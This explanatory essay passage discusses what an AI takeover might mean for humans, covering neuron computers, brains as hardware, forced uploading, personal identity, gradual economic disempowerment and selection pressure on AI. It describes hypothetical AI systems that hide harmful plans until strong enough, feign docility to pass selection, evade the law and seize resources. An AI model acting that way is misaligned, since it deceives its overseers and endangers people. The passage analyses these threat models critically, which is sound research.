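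Carlsmith lists several constraints on evolution that don't apply to engineers. Evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts, fit the brain inside a skull and build on earlier designs instead of starting over. Much of what the brain does might therefore be easy to do in some other way. But he also mentions the possibility that brains use chemical or electrical effects that digital computers can imitate only with great effort. If so, living tissue might be valuable for some tasks even to a very advanced AI.

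### Computers with living neurons

Some companies are already trying to compute with neurons. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* describes DishBrain, an experiment published in 2022 by researchers from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, in which a culture of about 800,000 neurons learned to play Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Their rallies got longer, though they never played well.

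The company now sells a computer called the CL1, with about 200,000 human neurons on a silicon chip. It makes the neurons from blood cells, and the machine can keep them alive for up to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. Early in 2026, the company showed the CL1 playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. As in the Pong experiment, software turns game events into electrical pulses and reads the neurons' responses.

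Other groups use organoids, which are small three-dimensional clumps of brain cells. In 2023, a team at Indiana University converted recordings of eight people's voices into patterns of electrical pulses and sent them to an organoid. Ordinary software then learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response with about 78 per cent accuracy. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents researchers online access to organoids.

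In August 2026, a rack of 20 CL1 units from Cortical Labs began running at the National University of Singapore. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives the rack 16 million neurons, but at the more widely reported 200,000 per unit it would have 4 million. A human brain has 86 billion. Cortical Labs also has a site with 120 units in Melbourne and hopes to expand the Singapore site to as many as 1,000. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* notes that the company isn't presenting the units as replacements for ordinary server farms.

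Its chief executive has said that a CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator. But *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company puts each unit at about 25 watts, more than a whole human brain uses. The calculator comparison might be true of the cells alone, since 200,000 neurons in a brain use only about 50 millionths of a watt. The rest of the power presumably goes to life support and electronics. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) points out that nobody has published a benchmark to support the energy claim.

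At 25 watts per unit, the CL1 uses over 500,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain does. Matching one brain's neuron count would take 430,000 units, which would draw about 11 megawatts and cost $15 billion at the list price of $35,000 each. About 100 kilowatts would be enough for conventional chips to match a brain, even at the top of Carlsmith's main range. Larger systems would probably use much less power per neuron than the CL1, because many cells could share the same pumps and electronics.

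These experiments show that people can train living neurons to do simple tasks, so neurons might have some value as hardware. But an AI that wanted neurons would have little reason to keep a person for them, because the cells grow in a dish. It could start with a blood sample and grow as many as it liked, in whatever arrangement suited the task, without having to feed a body or manage a person with their own goals.

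### Would an efficient brain protect its owner?

Suppose nonetheless that the highest estimates in Carlsmith's main range are right and an AI finds a way to use whole brains for its own work. Each person's brain would replace chips that draw 100 kilowatts, and supporting that person would take 10 kilowatts, so even an AI with no concern for people would have a reason to keep them alive.

An AI that used human brains as computing hardware would have no reason to keep people free or happy, except where misery made them work less well. It would also have reason to reduce the energy spent on maintaining them. The brain uses only about 20 of the body's 100 watts, and housing, travel and leisure take far more, so the most efficient arrangement might be a brain in a tank. If brains were valuable enough, the AI might breed more people. People used this way could be worse off than if their brains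 were useless to the AI, because it might then kill them quickly or leave them alone.

The same efficiency would benefit people who could refuse to work, because they could charge for their work, like the technician with solar panels that the AI couldn't touch. But an AI that had taken over would probably have removed their power to refuse.

Brains would be most useful to an AI early on, when it had few chips. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. Sharma estimates that all the world's AI hardware in 2024 could perform between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² operations a second, so its total capacity would have to double ten to twelve times to match the brains. But an AI at that stage would be unlikely to have the technology to connect itself to billions of brains, and could get more out of people by hiring them. It might also copy useful brains into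 software, if that ever becomes possible, and then no longer need the originals.

By the time an AI could build almost anything, human brains would be a tiny part of the computing hardware available to it. Today's chips, if powered by the Sun's entire energy output, would do nearly 50 trillion times as much computing as all human brains combined.

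## Could people be scanned, altered or kept without their consent?

An AI that had no use for people's work or brains might still keep people around in some form, either because its goals referred to them or because it cared about their survival just enough to pick whichever option took the fewest resources. In either case, people could survive and still lose most of what they value. We can calculate some of the resources needed, and neuroscientists can tell us how far brain scanning has come, but claims about what an AI would do rest on arguments about imagined cases.

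### Goals that mention people

Nick Bostrom calls it *perverse instantiation* when an AI achieves the goal its makers gave it in a way they would hate. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, behaves charmingly and makes money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it hides the idea and stays charming until it is.

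Rewording the goal does not obviously help. The philosopher John Danaher, summarizing the book's argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes some of Bostrom's attempts to do so. If programmers told an AI to make people smile but forbade it to interfere with their facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they asked it to make people happy instead, it might implant electrodes in their brains.

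In these cases the victims still exist, with their bodies and perhaps their memories. An AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure might leave no human being to feel it. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, describes an AI that continually doses vats of trillions of human dopamine circuits with chemicals.

Like Russell's cancer-curing system, such an AI could fully understand what its makers meant and go ahead anyway. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, contrasts it with the genies in stories, who twist wishes on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson. Bostrom's AI violates people's unstated wishes only as a side effect.

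Danaher mentions another objection, from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, that the argument assumes a kind of AI that nobody has to build. This is a fair objection to the original examples, since developers train today's systems instead of typing in their goals. But a system that learned from people's approval might come to pursue only the outward signs of approval.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepts that an AI might pick up strange preferences about people in this way, because people are so prominent in its training. He doubts that many of these preferences would last, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive. He guesses that, after an AI takeover, there is an 8 per cent chance that the AI causes many deaths because it actively wants to kill people or change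 them in ways as bad as death, and a 4 per cent chance that it causes extinction for the same reason. A commenter on his notes is more pessimistic, and expects that in 99 per cent of cases (a number the commenter admits to making up) any concern for people that survives in such an AI would lead only to crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" around the clock.

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic for a more general reason. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that valued fascination could nearly always build minds more fascinating than ours. Even if it liked something close to human beings best, they expect the result to be horrible.

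An AI that was fond of people might still alter them to suit its tastes. Pug breeders were fond of dogs, but they liked flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. An AI would have much better tools than a dog breeder, and it would leave people unaltered only if they already matched its tastes exactly.

This argument works for an AI that likes certain *features* of people. It is weaker for one that cares about particular individuals, because someone who loves an old dog does not replace it with a cuter one. It fails for an AI that cares about people getting what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could value everything people need to flourish, but they think this is one possibility among an enormous number. How likely training is to produce such an AI is a matter of judgement.

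### Uploading by force

An AI with a slight preference for people to go on existing would have to decide what counts as a person. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, while keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI could therefore care enough to keep the uploads but too little to keep the planet. It would scan everybody, run the copies on its own computers, and build over the places where they used to live.

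Running people as uploads on today's computers would not save any energy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a single mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second. If human neurons need about as many, the 86 billion in a human brain would need between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per joule, the figure used earlier for real AI workloads, one upload would draw 26 to 340 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a living person's food and habitat.

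Chips 200 times as efficient as today's would cut the power needed to run an upload to between 130 watts and 1.7 kilowatts. If the AI instead ran the copies at a thousandth of normal speed, today's chips would need only 26 to 340 watts per person. The copies wouldn't notice the slowdown, although each year they experienced would take a thousand years.

Scanning 8 billion brains would take time, but an AI in a hurry could preserve the brains first and scan them later. Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's method of mapping a brain. Researchers fix it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the neurons from one slice to the next. Fixed tissue keeps, so the imaging can be slow. With any such method, the original body is dead before the copy exists.

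The AI might also settle for something less than a copy. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an *emulation* if it behaves like the original brain because the same processes occur inside it, and a *simulation* if it only matches the brain's outward behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce her style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either remember or report that it couldn't. If an AI's slight preference was for things that talk and act like us, it could train simulations on our emails without scanning anyone.

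### How close is the technology?

Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the brains of only a few small animals.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Mapped synapse by synapse | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent | Cortex of nearly 10 million neurons, assembled from databases |
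| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent | Test runs near human scale, without a real brain's wiring |

In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and eats. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, distinguishes the measured parts of such models from the parts engineers add. A whole-brain model from 2024 uses measurements of which neurons connect and at how many points, but software predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits. The model gives every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

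The researchers then tuned one number in the 2024 model, the overall strength of a synapse, until switching on the sugar-sensing cells made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum. They tested the model's other predictions by activating particular cells in living flies with light, and found that some were correct and others were wrong. That is impressive for such a simple model. But the wiring map does not record how learning changes a connection, so nobody can tell whether anything the original fly had learned is preserved in the model.

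The simulated mouse cortex in the table ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, it has 26 billion synapses and uses data from two databases of cell types and connections. It therefore models mouse cortex in general, and no individual mouse has been uploaded.

One large obstacle to scanning human brains has been checking for mistakes in how software traces the neurons. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked, and the first release included only 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

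Better software is quickly reducing this burden. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. He now thinks the work could take about five years and $100 million, thanks to a method that swells tissue to 20 times its size, proteins that stain each neuron a different colour, and an AI tool that corrects the tracing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or about $86 billion for one human brain.

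A complete map would still not be enough to run somebody's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and that doing so in a living mammal faces severe physical limits. Researchers would have to infer how each part of a human brain behaves from that part's structure, but they don't know how to do that or which biological details matter. Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. He is forecasting what human researchers will do. A superintelligence might get there much sooner, but it would have to solve the same problems.

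### Records and alien buyers

An AI might scan people and never run the copies. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with some interest in its own history might preserve human brains "in amber", or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. Either would give the AI a record of what the Earth was once like. The people in the file would experience nothing, though someone could in principle run them later.

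The size of the file would depend on how well the AI understood brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a raw scan of one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes). They estimate that a working model would need 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or about a millionth as much storage in total. An AI that knew which details mattered could store a person compactly. If it wasn't sure, it would have a reason to keep the whole scan, or the brain itself.

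A stored person could also be experimented on. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for an AI harming conscious beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. One commenter there objects that this differs from the other failures because it doesn't stop anybody outside the computer from getting on with their life, but that is no reassurance to anybody inside it.

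In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI sells its records of humanity to aliens. The AI sends out probes to harvest every star it can reach, and far away the probes meet an alien civilisation defended by its own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity gets to keep living, and suggest that the people in the "alien zoo" could debate whether everyone had really died. They don't consider it a happy ending or a likely one, and write that it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

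This scenario requires aliens who are within reach and want to buy humans, and there is no evidence about either condition. The AI would need very few resources to keep the records. To use invented figures, if the records took a trillionth of its resources, even a 1 per cent chance of selling them for a billionth would give an expected return of ten times what they took. But an AI keeping records to sell would keep only what it expected the buyer to want. A few thousand brains and a copy of the internet might be enough, which would leave out nearly everyone.

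The seller could also sell the same person many times. Nobody could have meaningfully agreed to this in advance, because nobody would have known who the buyers were or what they wanted. A buyer who cared about human beings would presumably prefer living ones, which is one of several reasons an AI might spare people.

### Pets and exhibits

People might instead keep their bodies and live under an AI's care. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) compares this to the life of his two dogs. They are happy and well fed, have good healthcare and do no work, but their ancestors were wolves that hunted, formed packs and took risks.

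Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that humans are far more likely to become dependent and domesticated than extinct, because differences in intelligence usually lead to submission or parasitism rather than annihilation. Its example is people turning fierce wolves into loyal companions. This is a poor example because people tamed only some wolves and exterminated the rest across much of Europe and North America. The tame ones were also useful for hunting and guarding, and people would probably be less useful to a superintelligence.

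Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) shows what could go wrong even with a devoted keeper. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work, forbid anything dangerous, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. They treat unhappiness as a medical problem because they are responsible for people's welfare but don't have to respect their wishes.

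Domestication might also change people over many generations. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, imagines an AI that first encourages certain couples to have children, then adds genetic changes to prevent disease, and eventually controls all human reproduction. The post suggests that the resulting people might suffer much less than we do, just as dogs are generally happier than wolves in captivity. It also suggests that explaining what would be wrong with this is harder than it seems.

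Lack of consent explains only part of what would be wrong with an AI breeding people. Parents could object to the AI choosing their partners or their children's genes. The children couldn't easily complain that it had altered them, because without its choices other children would have been born instead. They could still object to their own lack of freedom, unless the AI had bred them not to mind it.

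An AI that wanted people as exhibits would not need many of them. It could keep the human species alive with 8,000 people and let the other 99.9999 per cent die.

### Is the copy the same person?

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection, including when they object to how they are treated after the upload. He also counts changes made to a person without their informed consent, if the person would consider the changes as bad as death or if the changes turn them into somebody extremely different. An AI that rewired everyone's brains to make them approve of it would have killed them under this definition, even if their bodies were still alive.

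Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive being uploaded. On the *psychological* view, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, you continue to exist wherever your memories and character continue, so if the copy is accurate enough, you wake up inside the computer. On the *bodily* view, you are a living organism, or at least a living brain, so destructive scanning kills you and the copy is a new person who remembers a life they never lived. Others believe survival depends on something further, such as a soul, in which case examining the copy could not show whether you had survived.

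In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that we should care less about whether the replica is the same person, because what matters is that somebody carries on with the traveller's memories, character and plans.

| View | Accurate upload, body destroyed | Brain rewired into a very different character | Scan stored but never run |
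|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Survives | Probably dies | Never wakes up |
| Bodily | Dies | Survives, badly changed | Dies |
| Parfit's | About as good as surviving | Loses more, the greater the change | Loses everything unless somebody runs it |

The psychological and bodily views imply opposite answers about whether a person survives uploading or rewiring. Greenblatt's test doesn't require choosing between them, because it counts either procedure as death if the person would object to it. As a result, two people could go through the same scan, and one would count as dead and the other as alive. That is acceptable if the purpose is to measure how badly things have gone for people by their own standards, but the test can't establish whether anyone would survive. If the bodily view is true, a woman who accepted uploading after long reflection would still die.

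Asking her copy afterwards would not show which view was correct. Whichever was correct, the copy would remember going to sleep and waking up, and would sincerely report that the procedure had worked.

Copies also create a difficulty that bodies don't. If an AI runs two copies from one scan, both remember being the original person, but they are two people, so they can't both be her. Some defenders of the psychological view reply that a person survives only if there is exactly one copy. That would mean an AI could kill somebody just by running her file a second time, which is hard to believe. Parfit took cases like this as evidence that identity isn't what matters. On his view, each of the alien buyers could mistreat a copy that was as good as the original person.

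All of this assumes that an emulated brain has experiences. No experiment has settled whether it would, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. If emulations feel nothing, a well-meaning AI that uploaded everybody would end human experience and might never find out.

### Rescue or seizure

Forced uploading might sometimes be a kindness. Doctors operate on unconscious patients in an emergency because they cannot ask, waiting would be fatal, and most people would want the operation. An AI could make the same case for scanning people without permission if they were about to die anyway.

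Whether the case holds depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an accurate copy would be her. If a rival AI is about to boil the oceans and nobody can stop it, uploading her is a rescue attempt that raises her chance of survival from zero to 50 per cent. But if the AI that scans her could have kept her alive in a shelter, uploading lowers her chance from nearly 100 per cent to 50, and the AI risks her life to save a tiny share of its resources.

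An AI that was boiling the oceans itself could stop. If it instead offered to upload people, it would be offering to rescue them from a danger it was causing, on condition that they then live somewhere it controlled.

Even in a real emergency, people may refuse to be uploaded. In many countries, a competent adult can refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and doctors must respect her decision even if they think her reasons are mistaken. Someone who holds the bodily view might see no benefit in being copied. Someone who holds the psychological view might have an even stronger reason to refuse, because she expects to be the one who wakes up and would be unable to escape whoever owns the file. Saving her life would not give anyone the right to keep her. Greenblatt's test takes account of this risk by making the verdict depend partly on what happens after the upload.

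An AI might claim to know, without asking people, what they would agree to on reflection. A superintelligence could well predict this better than their families. But the answer might depend on which arguments a person heard and in what order, and the AI would be choosing the arguments while having something to gain if the person agreed. An AI that cared about consent could keep people alive in their bodies, using very little of its resources, and let them take as long as they wanted to decide.

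## Could it happen through competition, without any AI seizing power?

People could lose the resources they live on even if no AI decided to take them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that if companies and governments replaced enough workers, officials and soldiers with AI, people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation and might even go extinct.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer the economy and the state by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that the economy, culture and the state can't function without people, and so can't neglect them too badly. No society has ever been able to do without its people, so the argument rests on economic theory and historical comparison.

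### Institutions that need people

Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Shops stock coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, the money would go to the AI's owners. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to rivals that replaced theirs. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but not for software. And if AI may soon do a job, firms and students have little reason to invest in training for it, which speeds up the replacement.

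An economy could leave people penniless and keep growing, because a company's customers can be other companies. A mine could sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a chip plant, which sells chips to the firm that runs the mine. The companies in such a closed loop wouldn't need people as workers or buyers. Kulveit and colleagues quote earlier work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who call this kind of loop a "production web".

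Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Troops may refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, but AI-controlled weapons might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI instead of people to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share a good deal of oil money with citizens but give them little say. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would starve. Even the loss of influence is not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. However, even oil states need human police and soldiers, and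 a state with advanced AI might not.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins the societies that adopt it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could also pass ideas on, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Stories about Sydney entered the text that companies use to train later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and the argument about culture is the most speculative part of their case. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that humans could eventually become a resource in cultural battles they barely understand, presumably because they would still control votes and money.

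Businesses can influence both the state and public opinion, which may make the state less likely to restrain the economy and the public less likely to restrain the state. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same on a larger scale.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs, either because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy or because so few human customers remain that nobody maintains the supply chains people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict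 or all three. His figure is a personal estimate, but economists have worked out more carefully how people might become unable to afford to live.

### Rising output, falling wages

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with machines that can do everything a worker can:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and tools, H is human labour and M is machine labour. The model adds H and M because an employer has no reason to prefer one to the other.

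If the economy can build more of every kind of capital (K) as the number of machines grows, wages don't have to fall, because each worker still has as much equipment as before. People's share of total income shrinks towards zero, but they earn the same amount. Slides from a conference of the NBER, an American economics institute, call this the "Panglossian world". The result changes if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land.

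Suppose 100 people work on 100 plots of land, and daily output is

Y = 20 × √(labour × land)

Under competition, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a plot earns what one more plot would add:

wage = 10 × √(land ÷ labour)

rent = 10 × √(labour ÷ land)

Each person also needs 2 units of food and other goods a day, and a fifth of a plot to live on. The homes stand on separate land, which rents for as much as the working plots. (These figures are invented, but the pattern follows Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis.)

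| Machine workers | Daily output | Daily wage | Daily rent per plot | Daily cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 2 | 50 | 12 |
| 9,900 | 20,000 | 1 | 100 | 22 |

By the time there are 300 machines, output has doubled and a day's wage no longer covers a day's living costs. People work as well as ever, but each has less land to work with, and competition from machines has raised the price of the land they live on.

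Korinek and Stiglitz show that this is a transfer from workers to landowners. The first machine adds about 10 units to daily output and earns about 10 for its owner. The 100 people together lose about 5 units in wages, and landowners gain about 5 in rent.

How far wages fall depends on what machines cost. Korinek (2021) points out that if AI can replace workers, wages settle at the cost of using a machine instead, which may be less than a person needs to live on. If a machine in the example costs 1 unit a day to build and run, firms will keep adding machines until the wage falls to 1 unit a day. This is the upkeep test operating through the market, so no AI has to decide whether anybody is worth keeping.

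Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines as two populations competing for the same resources. Each follows the rule

L′ = G(x) × L

where L is the population now, L′ is the population in the next period, and G(x) is the growth that x resources per head allow. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that food supply limits human numbers. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to lose this race in the long run unless somebody intervenes, because machines keep getting better at turning resources into more machines, while human biology hardly changes. People wouldn't necessarily starve. They might just decide, generation after generation, that they couldn't afford enough children to replace themselves.

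Wages might also give little warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do every task. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms combine people and AI, finds that unemployment can grow gradually and then jump. As AI gets better at coordinating work, firms grow larger, which at first makes human coordinators more valuable, but further progress makes them less valuable.

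*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), by contrast, assumes that people are needed to produce AI. In its model, the pay of workers who help make AI behaves differently from that of other workers, even if both groups are equally hard to replace elsewhere. The AI-producing workers' advantage would presumably disappear once AI could build more AI without them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate by Barnett of a 33 per cent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 67 per cent within a century. Besides a model like the one above, such estimates require judgements about how soon AI will be able to do every job and whether technology will relieve the shortage of land and energy. The Earth receives about 8,000 times as much energy in sunlight as people use, so energy could stay plentiful for a while, though waste heat would limit how much anyone could safely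 use on Earth.

### Who owns the land?

Suppose each of the 100 people owns one of the working plots. Their daily income from wages and rent then rises from 20 to 25, then 52, then 101, and stays far above the cost of living. Landowners therefore grow rich from the same machines that ruin people who live only on wages.

People wouldn't need to own much. Someone who owned the fifth of a plot she lived on wouldn't have to worry about rising rents. In the last row of the table, she would earn 1 unit a day and need 2 for food and other goods, so the rent from another hundredth of a plot would cover the difference.

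She might sell, though. Korinek and Stiglitz think people may be less patient than AI systems. The AI systems could also earn more from the land, so they would offer more for it. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might need a kind of "reservation", land they could use but not sell to AI. Energy gets used up, so people would instead need a permanent right to a regular supply, or an income that rose with the price of energy.

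Governments could tax the land instead. A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on work can discourage people from working. In the last row, a 21 per cent tax on the rent from the 100 working plots would pay for whatever people's wages didn't cover. The economy could easily afford this, but Korinek and Stiglitz leave aside whether governments would do it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places much of the protection in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would make people who used to live on wages depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes, which would give the government leverage over them. *Position* partly answers this by proposing to pass its tax before governments lose their incentive to look after people. That seems sensible,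 but a later government could repeal the tax. A country that taxed AI heavily might also fall behind countries that didn't, though owners couldn't avoid a tax on land by moving it abroad.

People could keep their property and still lose their influence. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth, and AI-run firms that effectively own themselves hold the rest. Suppose also that people spend most of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, while the firms reinvest everything and grow by 20 per cent. After 30 years, people would be more than four times as rich but own only 14 per cent of the total. Laws against AI owning assets would prevent this if governments enforced them.

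Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, so their disempowerment was relative. Absolute disempowerment would be more likely if AI systems stopped respecting human property. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that their remedies assume this won't happen, and compare people facing a far more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

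### Would selection favour AI that spends nothing on people?

Competition might also make AI systems less willing to leave people anything. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to make AI systems selfish. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

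For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI will tend to do better because it has more options, so other companies will copy it. Some developers may build AI that makes sacrifices for people, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic systems to outcompete it. This could happen quickly, since a new generation of AI might take only minutes.

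Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps AI to spread at people's expense, whatever the AI's intent. An AI that takes somebody's job would often count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. An AI could therefore be selfish in this sense and still spend something on people.

Competition would quickly weed out generosity that requires a large sacrifice, but it would hardly affect generosity that requires a tiny one. Suppose two AI-run companies each double in size every year, but one gives away a tenth of what it has at the end of each year. After ten years, it will be about a third as large as its rival. If it gave away only a billionth each year, it would take nearly 700 million years to fall to half its rival's size. The danger to humans is greatest while all industry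 is still on the Earth, because declining to build on farmland might then be a large sacrifice.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs docile by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI was still domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People chose which systems to develop and release, and they had good reason to reject any that seemed deceitful or power-seeking. OpenAI developed GPT-5, for example, rather than leaving GPT-4 to produce it by copying itself and competing in the wild.

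AI development also differs from evolution in the wild. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so there are no separate family lines, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small random changes to accumulate.

A clever AI might notice what people were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish in the first place. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out that the selfishness could come from somewhere else, such as a flaw in training.

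They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, because people have bred dogs to fight and an army might select AI for its ability to kill. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that outcomes depend on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he grants that Darwinian selection works as well in computers as in living things.

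If AI systems took over the design of their successors, they could still plan their own evolution, but they would select for whatever they wanted, which might have nothing to do with people.

Boudry and Friederich seem right that competition among companies won't automatically produce AI with a drive to dominate. Their objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which could happen even if every AI is perfectly obedient. AI companies, like breeders, select for what buyers want. If most buyers are AI-run firms, the best-selling AI may be one that is very good at turning farmland into data centres.

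### Rivals in a hurry

Even AI systems that would prefer to spare people might not do so during a conflict. For this reason, Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, as he wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that developing a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for a society as a whole but can win one contender a much larger share of the resources.

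Suppose two rival AIs are racing to build a decisive weapon, and each is equally likely to finish at any time in the same ten-day period. If one of them takes three extra days to avoid destroying people's food supply, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent. An AI would have to care a great deal about people to accept that drop.

Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, this danger would be brief, since an AI with no serious rivals would have no need to hurry, though he expects it to kill people for other reasons. The danger would be greatest if several AI systems stayed evenly matched for years. It could also arise without a takeover if governments at war let AI run their industries and each feared that protecting farmland would let the other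 side get ahead.

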